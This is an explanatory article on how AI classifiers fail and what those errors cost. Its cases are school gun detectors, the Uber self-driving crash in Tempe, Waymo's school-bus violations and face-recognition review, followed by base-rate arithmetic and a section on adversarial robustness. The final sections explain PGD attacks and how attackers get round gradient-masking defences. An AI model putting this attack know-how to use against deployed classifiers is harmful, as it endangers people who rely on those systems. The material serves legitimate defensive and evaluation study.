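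Monitoring staff can remove false alarms, but they could not have made up for this miss because they see only what the software flags. ZeroEyes says its analysts' screens stay blank until the software identifies a gun, and Omnilert's staff likewise review its software's alerts.

The ten shots at Antioch took 17 seconds. Even if a camera had detected the gun as the student drew it, a review as long as the one at Kenwood could have taken longer than the shooting. Sending police without that review would save time, but fewer than 1% of the alerts that reached Baltimore County's schools required police.

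## What happens when a vehicle acts on a wrong label?

School officials took up to two minutes to dismiss the alert at Kenwood High School. A car travelling at 44 miles per hour covers more than two kilometres in that time, so driving software has to act on its own labels within seconds. The software detects objects, labels each one, predicts where each will go and plans a path around them. A wrong label can lead to a wrong prediction and a bad plan even when the sensors locate the object correctly.

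A test car acted on a wrong label in Tempe, Arizona, on the evening of 18 March 2018 and killed Elaine Herzberg, aged 49, as she pushed her bicycle across a road. The car was a Volvo XC90 that Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had fitted with experimental driving software, and a safety driver sat behind the wheel. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the crash from the car's data in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

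### From first detection to impact

The car carried radars, cameras and a lidar, which measures distances with laser light, and none reported a fault. Radar detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was about 350 feet (107 metres) away. The table shows how the software labelled her from then on and where it predicted she would go.

| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Label | Predicted path |
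|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle | None; not in the car's way |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Other | Standing still, not in the car's way |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Standing still, not in the car's way |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Along the next lane to the left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between standing still and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Standing still, not in the car's way |
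| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Other | Standing still, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, fully in its way |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, fully in its way |

The label was never "pedestrian". Only at 1.2 seconds did the software recognise an emergency.

### How each new label changed the prediction

The software predicted an object's path from its earlier positions and from a goal that depended on its label. It predicted that a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would follow that lane. An object labelled "other" had no goal, so the software treated it as stationary and ignored it unless it was directly in the car's way.

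According to NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, the software also discarded an object's earlier positions whenever the object's label changed. Suppose a woman crosses a road at 1.4 metres per second. From two positions recorded a second apart, the software can calculate her speed and predict that in four seconds she will be 5.6 metres further across, which is more than a lane's width. With only her latest position, it can't calculate her speed and may predict that she will stay where she is.

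Keeping one wrong label would not necessarily have helped. At 3.9 seconds, the software had labeled her a vehicle for long enough to use her movement in its prediction, but it still predicted that she would travel along the left lane, as a vehicle would. Even the label "pedestrian" would have been only a partial remedy. If the software kept that label throughout, it could predict a crossing from a pedestrian's movement, but it did not assign pedestrians the goal of crossing when they were away from a crosswalk.

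At 1.5 seconds before impact, the software had labelled Herzberg "other" and she was partly in the car's lane. It planned to steer around her to the right, which was the direction she was walking. Three tenths of a second later, that path was no longer open.

### Why the car did not brake

Uber had programmed its software to pause for one second when an emergency needed hard braking, a feature called action suppression. During the pause, the software checked whether the hazard was real and the safety driver could take over, but no alarm sounded to alert her. Uber said it had added the pause because false detections might otherwise cause extreme manoeuvres.

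After the pause, the software would brake hard only if that could prevent the collision. Otherwise, it would sound an alert and slow the car gradually, without braking hard to soften the impact. The alert came 0.2 seconds before the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

The pause probably mattered less than the late recognition and the limits on braking. Judging by the recorded speeds, the car was about 22 metres from Herzberg when the software recognised the emergency. Uber had limited how hard the car could brake (7 m/s²) and how quickly the braking could build up (5 m/s³), so the car would have needed over a second to reach full braking. Within those limits, it would still have hit her at roughly 30 to 35 mph even if it had started braking at once. With the build-up limit that Uber adopted later, 20 m/s³, it would have hit her at a little over 20 mph.

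The Volvo's factory-installed emergency braking could have done better, but Uber's software switched it off because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no mechanism for prioritising one system's commands over the other's. Volvo simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movement. In the simulations, its system started braking 1.4 seconds before impact, only 0.2 seconds earlier than Uber's software recognised the emergency. The simulated car avoided her in 17 cases and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. Volvo was testing its own product and assumed that the sensors worked perfectly. But Thatcham Research, a British vehicle testing organisation, recreated the crash on a test track with a dummy, and a standard Volvo XC90 either avoided the dummy or slowed down considerably.

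### The safety driver and the company

The safety driver's phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip. She spent 34% of the driving time on public roads looking down towards where she had put it. She looked down again 6 seconds before impact, looked up with about a second left, and began to steer 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg. The NTSB estimates that an attentive driver would have had 2 to 4 seconds to notice Herzberg and prevent the crash.

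The NTSB named the driver's inattention as the probable cause and called it a typical effect of automation complacency, in which people monitor a machine less carefully because it rarely fails. She had completed the same route 73 times with the software in control. Her complacency differed from automation bias because she was not looking at the evidence against the machine.

Uber's procedures made such a lapse more dangerous. In autumn 2017 it cut the crew of each test car from two people to one, partly so that it could run more cars. It rarely reviewed the video from the cameras facing its drivers, even though its checks between April 2017 and February 2018 had found 18 drivers breaking its phone rules. It had no safety department. Uber trained its drivers to watch for people crossing away from crosswalks, and the drivers said they met them routinely, but the software still could not assign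 pedestrians the goal of crossing there. Uber was relying on the driver to make up for a known gap in the software, without checking that she was watching the road.

Visual Expert, a website about human factors in accidents, objects that NTSB left the driving software out of the contributing factors. NTSB did criticise the software in its findings, concluding that Uber had not adequately managed the risk of misclassifying a pedestrian. But its statement of probable cause focuses on the driver and the organisations, and someone who read only that statement could miss how much the changing labels mattered.

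### Braking for nothing and failing to brake

A car that brakes on weaker evidence will hit fewer people but will also stop needlessly more often, and a needless hard stop can cause the vehicle behind to hit the car. Uber's records list 37 crashes and incidents that happened while its software was in control before the Tempe crash. In 25 of them, another vehicle struck the test car from behind. NTSB does not report how many of these followed unnecessary braking, so the figures cannot measure the harm from false alarms.

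Waiting for more evidence reduces false alarms, but the car keeps moving while it waits. At 44 mph, a car that waits one second and then brakes at 7 m/s² travels about 48 metres before it stops, 20 while waiting and 28 while braking. At 25 mph it travels about 20 metres, 11 while waiting and 9 while braking, so the same wait is much safer at low speed.

After the crash, Uber removed the pause and allowed hard braking even when braking could only soften an impact. The company reported no increase in false alarms, but it was then testing at no more than 25 mph on a one-mile loop. That result does not show how often the new software would have braked unnecessarily at 45 mph.

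Prompt braking can reduce the speed of a collision. On 23 January 2026, a driverless Waymo taxi in Santa Monica, California, hit a girl who had run into the road near her school. According to Waymo's account, reported in *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026), the car detected her as soon as she began to emerge from behind a stopped vehicle and slowed from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before it hit her. Waymo estimates from its model that an attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph.

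Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026) reports that NTSB's preliminary findings confirm that the car was travelling at 17 mph and braked, and that the girl had minor injuries. Research detectors miss children more often than adults, but nothing in these accounts suggests that this car failed to detect the girl. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety, is instead examining how Waymo's cars are meant to behave near schools at drop-off and pick-up times. A car that approaches a school more slowly doesn't need to detect a child as early to stop in time.

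### What a second sensor or a memory can correct

Sensor fusion, or combining sensors, can reduce either kind of error, depending on the rule for combining them. The error rates in the table are invented, and the camera and radar errors are assumed to be independent.

| Rule | Real obstacles missed | False alarms on a clear road |
|---|---|---|
| Camera alone | 5% | 1% |
| Radar alone | 10% | 2% |
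| Brake if either detects an obstacle | 0.5% | about 3% |
| Brake only if both detect it | 14.5% | 0.02% |

Having several cameras gives less protection than these figures suggest when fog or glare affects them all at once. NHTSA is investigating this problem in Tesla's Full Self-Driving, a camera-based system that a human driver must supervise. Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions* reports that the investigation covers about 3.2 million vehicles and nine incidents, one of which killed a pedestrian. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, the software did not detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or did not warn the driver until immediately before the crash. In further crashes NHTSA found in Tesla's responses, the software also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

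These findings directly concern perception, although the investigation is still open. Tesla has updated the function that detects poor visibility, but according to further analysis, the update would have affected only three of the nine crashes. Jalopnik argues that radar would have helped, because fog and glare hardly affect it. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, had defended removing radar by saying that it added more noise than useful information. Testing the same software in fog with and without radar, and counting both missed vehicles and needless stops, could show whether radar helps more than it hurts.

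But Uber's car had radar and lidar, and both detected Herzberg. More sensors would not have fixed how the software used the measurements.

Tracking an object over time can also filter out brief errors. If the camera in the table had to detect an obstacle in three pictures in a row, and its errors were independent, false alarms would fall from 1 in 100 to 1 in a million, while the share of real obstacles detected would fall from 95% to 86%. A reflection that lasts for several pictures would still cause a false alarm. A car that keeps road signs in memory after they disappear from view will also keep a false one.

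Uber's software had the opposite fault, in that it threw away good position measurements whenever the label changed. A later version kept all the earlier positions and could predict that a pedestrian would cross outside a crosswalk. When Uber ran the crash's sensor data through a version from September 2018, the software labelled Herzberg a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact, predicted her path correctly and began braking more than 4 seconds before the impact. This was the company's own test on a crash it had already studied, so it does not show how the software would handle a different crash.

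### Gates, school zones and school buses

Official documents often do not establish whether a car failed to recognise something or recognised it and responded badly. Waymo recalled the software in 1,212 vehicles in May 2025 after collisions with chains, gates and similar barriers. In *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025), published by NHTSA, the company attributes the collisions to how the software detected the object "or how the Waymo ADS responded to the detection". The report lists 16 collisions between December 2022 and December 2024, none causing injury, but does not separate them by cause.

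NHTSA opened another file, *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026), after receiving a petition in September 2026 about Tesla's robotaxis. The petitioner alleges that the cars drive too fast in these zones and linked to three videos. Even if the allegation is true, the cause could be a missed sign, an outdated map or a badly chosen rule.

Waymo's cars have also repeatedly driven past stopped school buses. According to NHTSA, as quoted in The Independent's *Waymo under investigation after report self-driving taxis didn’t stop for school bus*, one of them stopped briefly at a side street in Atlanta on 22 September 2025, then turned in front of a bus and drove down its left side, past the extended stop sign, while students were getting off. Waymo told ConsumerAffairs that the flashing lights and stop sign were not visible from the car's angle (*How do self-driving cars behave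 around school buses?*). That would make it a perception problem, but no regulator has confirmed Waymo's explanation.

Waymo gave a different cause when it recalled the software in 3,067 vehicles that December. According to its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the cars slowed or stopped for a bus, then drove on while its lights were still flashing or its stop sign was still out. Waymo had programmed them not to obstruct "priority vehicles", including school buses. A software release in August 2025 changed how the cars predicted other road users' behaviour, and some then calculated that they were in the way of the bus or another priority vehicle and should move on. A car could therefore recognise the bus correctly and still pass it, because the rule against obstructing the bus overrode the rule for stopping.

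Waymo finished updating the cars in November 2025, but violations continued. On 12 January 2026 in Austin, Texas, a Waymo car correctly stopped for a bus that was picking up students and sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", which led the car to drive past the extended stop signs. Five other vehicles also passed the bus. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report, does not explain why the software sent the question or why the assistant was wrong.

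Waymo's safety chief, Mauricio Peña, told CBS News he was confident that the company's cars performed better around school buses than human drivers (*NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*). He said human drivers in Austin had improperly passed school buses more than 10,000 times a year. CBS News put the total for Waymo's cars there at two dozen or more. But there are far more human drivers than Waymo cars, so a fair comparison would need the number of times each group encountered a stopped bus.

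In November 2026, NHTSA began investigating whether the recall had worked, because most of the reported incidents had happened after the update. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports that the investigation covers 2,895 vehicles and will also examine what caused the later violations. Waymo replied that it had improved the cars' behaviour and had received no citations since March. The lack of citations is weak evidence that the violations have stopped, because the first violation that Waymo traced to the recalled software did not lead to a citation either.

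## Why does an accuracy figure say so little about harm?

Every wrong answer lowers a classifier's accuracy by the same amount. Mistaking a clarinet for a gun costs no more accuracy than mistaking it for an oboe, but nobody locks down a school over an oboe. An estimate of harm has to weigh each error by its consequences:

expected harm = sum over all kinds of case of (how often the case occurs × probability of an error × cost of the error)

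Accuracy doesn't account for how much harm each error does. It also depends on the mix of test images, which may contain far more guns, or far fewer lookalikes, than the place where the system will run. And because accuracy is a percentage, it stays the same whether the system examines a hundred people a day or a million.

The invented face verification gate had the same accuracy at a lax and a strict threshold. Suppose that admitting a stranger does 50 times as much harm as turning away a rightful user. The lax threshold admits 10 strangers and turns away 16 users, which causes 10 × 50 + 16 = 516 units of harm. The strict threshold admits 2 strangers and turns away 24 users, which causes 2 × 50 + 24 = 124 units. By switching from the lax threshold to the strict one, the operator could avoid about three quarters of the harm without changing the accuracy.

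The harm from an error depends on people as well as on the classifier. A false alarm that a reviewer dismisses usually takes up a minute or two, but the one at Kenwood High School ended with teenagers in handcuffs even though reviewers had dismissed it.

### Looking for something rare

Suppose a gun detector examines a million people, 10 of whom are armed. If it detects 99% of armed people and wrongly flags 0.1% of unarmed people, it will raise about 10 true alarms and 1,000 false ones. Only about 1% of its alarms will be correct, a share called the positive predictive value.

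The detector makes about 1,000 errors in a million cases, so its accuracy is 99.9%. A detector that never raises an alarm would miss all 10 real cases but make no other errors, so its accuracy would be 99.999%, and a buyer comparing accuracy alone would choose it.

The base rate is how common the target is among everything the system examines. The table shows the same detector at three base rates.

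| Armed people per million | True alarms | False alarms | Positive predictive value | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 1,000 | 1% | 99.9% |
| 1,000 | 990 | 999 | 50% | 99.9% |
| 100,000 | 99,000 | 900 | 99% | 99.8% |

The accuracy hardly changes, but the chance that an alarm is correct goes from 1% to 99%. A developer who tested the detector on equal numbers of armed and unarmed people would find that 99.9% of its alarms were correct. A school that relied on this figure would greatly overestimate how often its own alarms were correct.

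The working detector misses 9.9 fewer armed people on average than the one that does nothing, but it raises 1,000 false alarms. Under the harm formula, it therefore reduces harm if a miss is at least 101 times as harmful as a false alarm. This assumes that every true alarm comes in time to prevent the harm. If only half of them do, a miss has to be at least 202 times as harmful.

### Searching 40 million faces

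In face identification, a tiny error rate applies to a huge number of comparisons. According to Edakoth, Howard and colleagues (2026), in *Detection of false positives by human reviewers*, modern algorithms can keep false positives below one in a million comparisons while missing fewer than 1% of true matches, on images like those governments use. A database of 40 million photographs, about the size of Florida's, gives

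40,000,000 × 1/1,000,000 = 40

expected false candidates for each search. If the person sought is in the database and the algorithm finds him, he will be one of about 41 people above the threshold. If he is not, all of them are innocent. To bring the expected number of false candidates down to one, the operator would need a false positive rate of one in 40 million.

The actual number depends on the quality of the photograph, the threshold and how many people in the database resemble the person in it. Some police searches return long lists regardless of the scores. The search that led to Robert Williams's arrest in Detroit returned 243 images, and the examiner picked the one the algorithm ranked ninth, according to *What Happens to Accuracy When Photo Lineups Contain Non-Mated Rank-One Images* (2026).

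### Baltimore City's scanners

School scanners in Baltimore City are an example of screening with a low base rate. They use low-frequency radio sensors, not cameras, to check for objects shaped like weapons as students walk between two pillars. Evolv makes the system, and the city's school board approved more than $5 million to install it. Kenwood is in a separate district, Baltimore County.

School officials told a city council committee that the scanners in 27 high schools process 14,000 entries each morning and that about 30% trigger an alert (CBS News, *False alarms, cost with AI weapons detection system in schools*). That makes about 4,200 alerts a day, nearly all for items such as laptops, cans and drink containers. The scanners detected no weapons in the previous school year and one BB gun in the current one. WCBM, a local radio station, reports that the 14,000 figure comes from a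 pilot programme, so the current number may differ.

An earlier pilot at six schools found 10 weapons from over 73,000 scans and over 17,500 alerts, according to Baltimore Fishbowl's *Baltimore City considers new weapons detection system for all public high schools*. The article gives the share of alerts that led to a weapon as 1%, but 10 out of 17,500 is about 0.06%, or one in 1,750. WMAR correctly reported that the share was below 1%.

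If the scanners missed nothing during the pilot, their accuracy was about 76%. A scanner with its alarm disconnected would have scored 99.99%. This comparison is useless for deciding whether to keep the scanners, because accuracy gives the same weight to searching a school bag needlessly as to letting a gun into a classroom.

The number of weapons found doesn't show how many the scanners missed. In October 2022, a student in Utica, New York, carried a hunting knife through an Evolv scanner and attacked another student later that day, according to *AI scanner didn't detect a knife used in school attack*. Baltimore City's chief of staff for schools, Alison Perkins-Cohen, thinks the scanners deter students from bringing weapons. If scanners found no weapons for a year, they might have deterred students, but they might also have missed several weapons, or hardly anyone might have tried to bring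 one.

### Why an attacker breaks the average

An average error rate predicts harm only if cases come up about as often in use as they did in the test, and an attacker chooses which cases come up. Suppose a classifier mislabels one picture in a million. Someone submitting random pictures would need about a million attempts to cause an error, but an attacker can search at home for one that the classifier mislabels and then use it every day. The frequency of that case in the harm formula then rises from almost zero to whatever the attacker wants.

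A classifier's worst-case accuracy can be far below its average accuracy. The network that Ilyas and colleagues attacked classified over 95% of ordinary photographs correctly, but none of the altered ones.

An average over attacks can also understate the risk. Only two of the 30 combinations that Wang and colleagues tried on production cars hid the sign, but an attacker with a car to practise on would discard the 28 that failed. The attacker could then try a successful pattern on other cars of that model until the manufacturer changed the software.

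People can also bypass a detection system. Students in Baltimore City have to take binders, laptops and umbrellas out of their bags before they walk through the scanner, to avoid false alarms. One student, Ethan Eblaghie, told Government Technology he worried that others could hide knives in binders and other items that the scanner never examines. Education Week (2026) reports that a student shot and wounded four people at a Dallas school after a classmate let him in through a locked side door. The school had metal detectors at its entrance, but even a perfect detection rate there would have made no difference, because he didn't walk through them.

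But a worst-case figure doesn't measure harm either, because it leaves out how often anyone attacks. Nearly every ordinary network fails under a strong enough white-box attack, but nobody tries one on most of them. To estimate the harm from attacks, an operator needs the number of attempts, the success rate of the best attack available to the attackers, and the damage each success does. The number of attempts is the hardest to estimate, partly because it may rise once people know an attack works.

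### The same people, again and again

An average also doesn't show how errors are distributed among people. A thousand false alarms could affect a thousand people once each or ten people a hundred times each. In the British test of the Corsight algorithm, most false alerts at one threshold involved the same woman.

Such repetition is more likely when many organisations use the same model. Suppose five shops each use a face recognition system that wrongly turns away 1% of customers. If the systems make independent errors, all five will wrongly turn away only one customer in ten billion (0.01⁵). If the shops use the same model with the same photographs and threshold, all five will wrongly turn away the same 1% of customers, although the error rate at each shop is unchanged.

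*Picking on the Same Person* (2022) calls this "outcome homogenization". In its tests on standard fairness data sets, systems trained on the same data reliably tended to fail the same people. The effect was generally stronger for individuals than for groups, so an audit that compares only group averages would miss part of it.

Sharing a model also has the advantage that its errors affect fewer people. With five independent systems, about 4.9% of customers would have trouble at one or more shops, compared with 1% if the shops share a model. The total number of errors is the same. Sharing does more harm if being excluded from every shop is more than five times as bad as being excluded from one. It probably is for somebody who needs a job or a bank account, because they have nowhere else to apply.

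A more accurate shared model does not necessarily solve this. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) uses a mathematical model of decisions such as hiring and lending to show that decisions can get worse overall when all decision-makers adopt the same algorithm, even if that algorithm is more accurate than the alternative for each of them alone. This can happen without an attack or any other unexpected shock. An attack would add to the problem, because an adversarial example that fools a shared model can be reused wherever that model runs.

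### How well people catch a false match

Defenders of police face recognition argue that a false candidate should do no harm because a person checks it. *Peepers & Pixels* (2025) says critics misunderstand the tool, which is meant to support an investigation, and cites police guidelines that call human review "arguably the most important" step. Experiments have measured how well people do this review.

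Edakoth and colleagues showed 801 untrained volunteers pairs of clear, passport-style photographs without telling them what the algorithm had decided. Most pairs showed two different people whom one of four commercial algorithms had scored as very similar. The volunteers mistook the two people for one in 8.5% of the pairs that would pass only a loose threshold (a false positive rate between one in 1,000 and one in 10,000) and in 21% of those that would pass a strict threshold (between one in 100,000 and one in a million). They also recognised only 67% of the pairs that did show the same person.

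A strict threshold therefore makes each remaining error harder to catch, but it leaves far fewer errors. Of a million comparisons between strangers, about 900 fall into the loose range and 9 into the strict one. At the volunteers' error rates, reviewers would miss about 77 of the 900 and about 2 of the 9. The researchers chose the most similar pairs in each range, so reviewers would probably miss fewer if the pairs were typical.

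These error rates may be too low for a search of 40 million faces, because Edakoth and colleagues drew their pairs from only about 2,000 people. They expect reviewers to do worse with the closer lookalikes in a larger database. Even if reviewers judged the 40 false candidates one by one and wrongly accepted only 21% of them, about eight innocent people would remain. *Accuracy and fairness of facial recognition technology in real-world, low-quality police images* also warns that newer algorithms may return more plausible wrong candidates.

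Professional experience does not always help. In *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*, White, Dunn and colleagues (2015) gave people lists of eight faces that an older Cognitec program had picked from over a million Australian passport photographs. Half of the lists included the person sought. Passport staff who checked such lists daily were right 48.1% of the time, about the same as untrained participants (47.6%), and staff with more years in the job did no better. Seven specialist examiners were right 69.1% of the time, but that still left errors on almost a third of the lists. Their higher score suggests that selection or training can help, though the study could not separate the two.

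*What Happens to Accuracy When Photo Lineups Contain Non-Mated Rank-One Images* describes an experiment in which Australian government face examiners worked with lists of 10, 50 and 100 images. They made more false identifications and found fewer of the right people when the lists were longer.

### How the machine's answer changes the human one

Reviewers in these experiments judged the faces without seeing the program's verdict. In practice they often see it, which can lead to automation bias. Fysh and Bindemann (2018), in *Human–Computer Interaction in Face Matching*, found that people became less accurate whenever the label on the screen was wrong.

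Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020), in *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, tested how labelling a pair of faces "same" or "different" affected the judgments of 376 volunteers. When the faces belonged to different people, volunteers wrongly judged them to be the same person 19% of the time with no label, 25% when the pair was labelled "same" and 17% when it was labelled "different". Whether volunteers believed the label came from a computer or a human made no difference. The labels changed how much resemblance volunteers required before accepting a match, but did not measurably reduce their ability to tell faces apart.

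People also overrule a program when it is right. In *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* (Hua, Hancock and Carragher, 2025), 129 people judged whether pairs of faces matched, then saw the answer of a program that was right 92.3% of the time and could change their own. Their accuracy rose from 65.3% to 78.9%, but they would have done better by copying the program every time. When the program was wrong, their accuracy fell. They switched to its wrong answer in 33% of cases where they had called their first answer a guess, and in 6.7% of cases where they had felt certain. The program made only six errors in 78 pairs, too few to show reliably whether time pressure makes people accept more of them.

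The base rate affects human reviewers too. *Automated face recognition assists with low‐prevalence face identity mismatches* (Mueller, Hancock and colleagues, 2024) cites an earlier experiment in which people missed 25% of mismatched faces when half of all pairs were mismatches, but nearly 50% when only a tenth were. Making a case rarer can therefore make an error on it more likely, so the terms of the harm formula are not independent. A laboratory test with equal numbers of matches and mismatches will overestimate how many impostors a border guard catches.

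In Mueller and colleagues' experiments, a tenth of the pairs were mismatches and the program made no errors. They told participants that the program was over 99.9% accurate, yet no participant got every pair right. People who saw only "match" or "mismatch" were more inclined to answer "match" than those who saw a similarity score, and their confidence rose equally whether the program's decision was clear or borderline.

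Confidence scores can also mislead people, although the evidence is mixed. In *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches*, Stewart and Kukucka (2025) asked 149 people to compare a suspect with three candidates, none of whom was the suspect. In one task, 74% still picked somebody. The researchers had randomly assigned the candidates confidence scores of 98, 90 and 84. People rated the face with the highest score as most similar to the suspect, but they picked all three about equally often.

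In the other task, 57% of participants picked a candidate, and random notes about the candidates' pasts strongly influenced which one they chose. Of those who picked, 51.2% chose the candidate who had supposedly committed similar crimes, compared with 33% in an even split. The participants were not trained examiners, and most failed an attention check, so the percentages may not apply to the police. But police databases often display a criminal record next to the picture, even though it is not evidence that two photographs show the same face.

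### When many false alarms are worth it

Companies that make weapon detectors accept many false alarms because a missed gun can kill. The harm formula supports this choice if review is quick and reliable. In the example with 10 armed people in a million, dismissing 1,000 false alarms at a minute each would take about 17 hours, which most people would accept to stop ten guns.

The calculation changes if reviewers make mistakes. If they let 1% of the false alarms through, armed officers will confront about 10 unarmed people. If they also dismiss a fifth of the true alarms, the whole system will catch 79% of guns instead of 99%. Frequent false alarms may cause such mistakes. Nikita Ermolaev of IPVM, which researches security equipment, told the Dallas Observer that operators may not pay enough attention to alarms when so many are false.

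According to Louisville Public Media (2023), Evolv has said it screened 350 million people in 2022 and detected 176,000 weapons, about one for every 2,000 people. These numbers leave out false alarms and missed weapons, so they don't justify the false alarms. They also don't show how many of the weapons would have been found without the scanners. In the Charlotte-Mecklenburg schools, one of the three guns found that school year was found at an Evolv scanner, and staff discovered the other two before anyone tried to bring them into a building.

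To justify the trade-off, a school district would need to know how many weapons the scanners miss. It could find out by sending staff through unannounced with test weapons. It would need about 300 passes without a miss to show, with 95% confidence, that the scanners detect at least 99% of weapons like those tested, carried in the same ways. The district would also have to record how long each search takes, which students it affects, and how often a false alarm leads to force or a call to the police. Comparing the results with those of ordinary metal detectors would show what the new scanners add. The figures CBS News reports for Baltimore City cover entries, alerts and weapons found, but not missed weapons or how the searches affected students.

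The defence is weaker for face searches. Missing a match in a theft case rarely leads to a death, but a false match that survives review can put someone in jail for weeks. A police force could test the defence by counting from its own records how many searches it ran, how many produced a suspect, how many of those suspects it arrested, and how many of the arrests were wrong. The last count would be too low, since some wrongly arrested people never prove their innocence.

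## How robust can a classifier be made, and at what cost?

The most successful defence against small perturbations is adversarial training, which attacks a network throughout its training and teaches it to label the altered pictures correctly. On CIFAR-10, it has raised robust accuracy from zero to about 75% at a perturbation budget of 8/255. These networks take far more computing to train and usually label fewer unaltered photographs correctly.

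### Training on the worst case

Ordinary training looks for weights θ that make the average loss over the training photographs as small as possible. Mądry and colleagues put an attacker inside that average:

minimum over θ of the average over (x, y) of [maximum over δ of L(θ, x + δ, y)]

Here x is a photograph, y is its correct label and δ is any change within the budget. The attack looks for the δ that makes the loss as large as possible, and training adjusts the network to make that largest loss as small as possible. If the loss for a photograph stays low enough even at the worst δ, no change within the budget can make the network mislabel it.

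In practice, a program can only approximate both parts. Mądry and colleagues used a budget of 8 out of 255 for CIFAR-10, and one update of the weights went as follows:

1. The program takes a batch of training photographs and moves each to a random point within the budget.
2. With the weights fixed, it runs seven steps of projected gradient descent (PGD), each of size 2, to raise the loss for the correct label.
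3. With the altered pictures fixed, it calculates the gradient for the weights and adjusts them to lower the loss. An altered cat keeps the label "cat".

When the same photograph comes up again, the program attacks it afresh, because the old perturbation suited the old weights.

The third step holds the perturbation fixed, although the worst perturbation depends on the weights. Danskin's theorem explains why this can still work. Suppose the worst perturbation of a photograph gives a loss of 2.0 and the next worst gives 1.5. A small adjustment of the weights changes both losses only slightly, so the first perturbation is still the worst, and reducing its loss reduces the maximum. Neural networks don't meet the theorem's conditions exactly, and PGD finds only an approximate maximum, but in the experiments the loss on attacked pictures fell steadily during training.

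Adversarial training requires a strong attack and a large network. When Mądry and colleagues trained with the one-step FGSM at this budget, the network adapted to the narrow range of perturbations FGSM produces and remained defenceless against PGD. Some small networks that could learn a task through ordinary training gave every image the same label when trained against PGD.

"Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks" reports that its larger CIFAR-10 network had 95.2% accuracy on clean images after ordinary training. After adversarial training, the network had 87.3% accuracy on clean images and 45.8% under a 20-step PGD attack.

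A linear classifier for cats and dogs shows one reason why adversarial training lowers clean accuracy. If a pixel's value, measured from the midpoint between the two classes, averages +d for dogs and −d for cats, then a weight w of the right sign contributes |w| · d to the correct answer on average. An attacker who can shift the value by ε can reduce that contribution to |w| · (d − ε). When d is smaller than ε, the pixel helps on ordinary photographs but does harm under attack, so adversarial training pushes its weight towards zero. The classifier then loses whatever the pixel contributed to its clean accuracy. This fits the view of Ilyas and colleagues that ordinary networks rely on useful but fragile patterns.

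### Defences that only hid the gradient

Many other defences seemed to give more protection for less effort. Some worked only because they left the attacker without a usable gradient, a fault called gradient masking.

If a program rounds every pixel value to the nearest multiple of 32 before classifying the picture, both 118 and 119 become 128, so the slope at that pixel is zero and PGD has no direction to follow. But an attacker with a budget of 8 can still lower 118 to 110, which the program rounds to 96. The network then receives 96 instead of 128, a change of 32, which is four times the budget.

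Attackers have several ways round such a defence. They can calculate the gradient as if the rounding step left every value unchanged, which often gives a good enough direction. If the defence alters the picture at random, they can average the gradient over many random draws, just as expectation over transformation averages it over viewing angles. They can also build the adversarial example on an undefended network and transfer it. According to *AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026), a review of how researchers test robustness, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner described gradient masking as a systematic failure in 2018 and broke seven defences from that year's ICLR, a leading machine learning conference.

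To look for signs of masking, a tester can check whether extra steps make an attack more damaging and whether an attacker who has the network's weights does more damage than one who doesn't. The network that Mądry and colleagues trained passes both checks. Its accuracy was 56.1% under one-step FGSM, 50.0% under seven steps of PGD and 45.8% under twenty, but 64.2% on seven-step PGD examples transferred from a separately trained copy. If the transferred examples had done more damage than the direct attack, the direct attack would probably have been failing to find damaging examples that existed.

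The problem continued after 2018. Diffusion-based purification adds noise to a picture and then removes it with an image generator, which is meant to remove the perturbation too. Talluri describes work by Kassis and colleagues (2025), who found that this protection collapsed once they calculated the gradient correctly and sampled the random noise properly. Taking a majority vote over several purified copies did not prevent the collapse.

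### A common test

Until 2020, researchers usually chose the attacks for testing their own defences, and a badly tuned attack made a defence look stronger than it was. Croce and Hein's AutoAttack replaced these choices with a fixed set of four attacks that need no tuning. Two are versions of PGD, one searches for the smallest change that alters the label, and one uses only the network's scores, so it works even when the gradient is hidden. A picture counts towards robust accuracy only if all four attacks fail. Talluri reports that Croce and Hein retested more than 50 defended models and found lower robust accuracy than the original papers had reported in all but one case, often by more than 10 percentage points.

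RobustBench, a public leaderboard, ranks models by their accuracy under AutoAttack. In its list from late 2020, an ordinarily trained network had 94.78% clean accuracy and 0.00% robust accuracy. Four proposed defences had robust accuracies between 0.00% and 1.35%. The network of Mądry and colleagues had 44.04%, close to the figure they reported.

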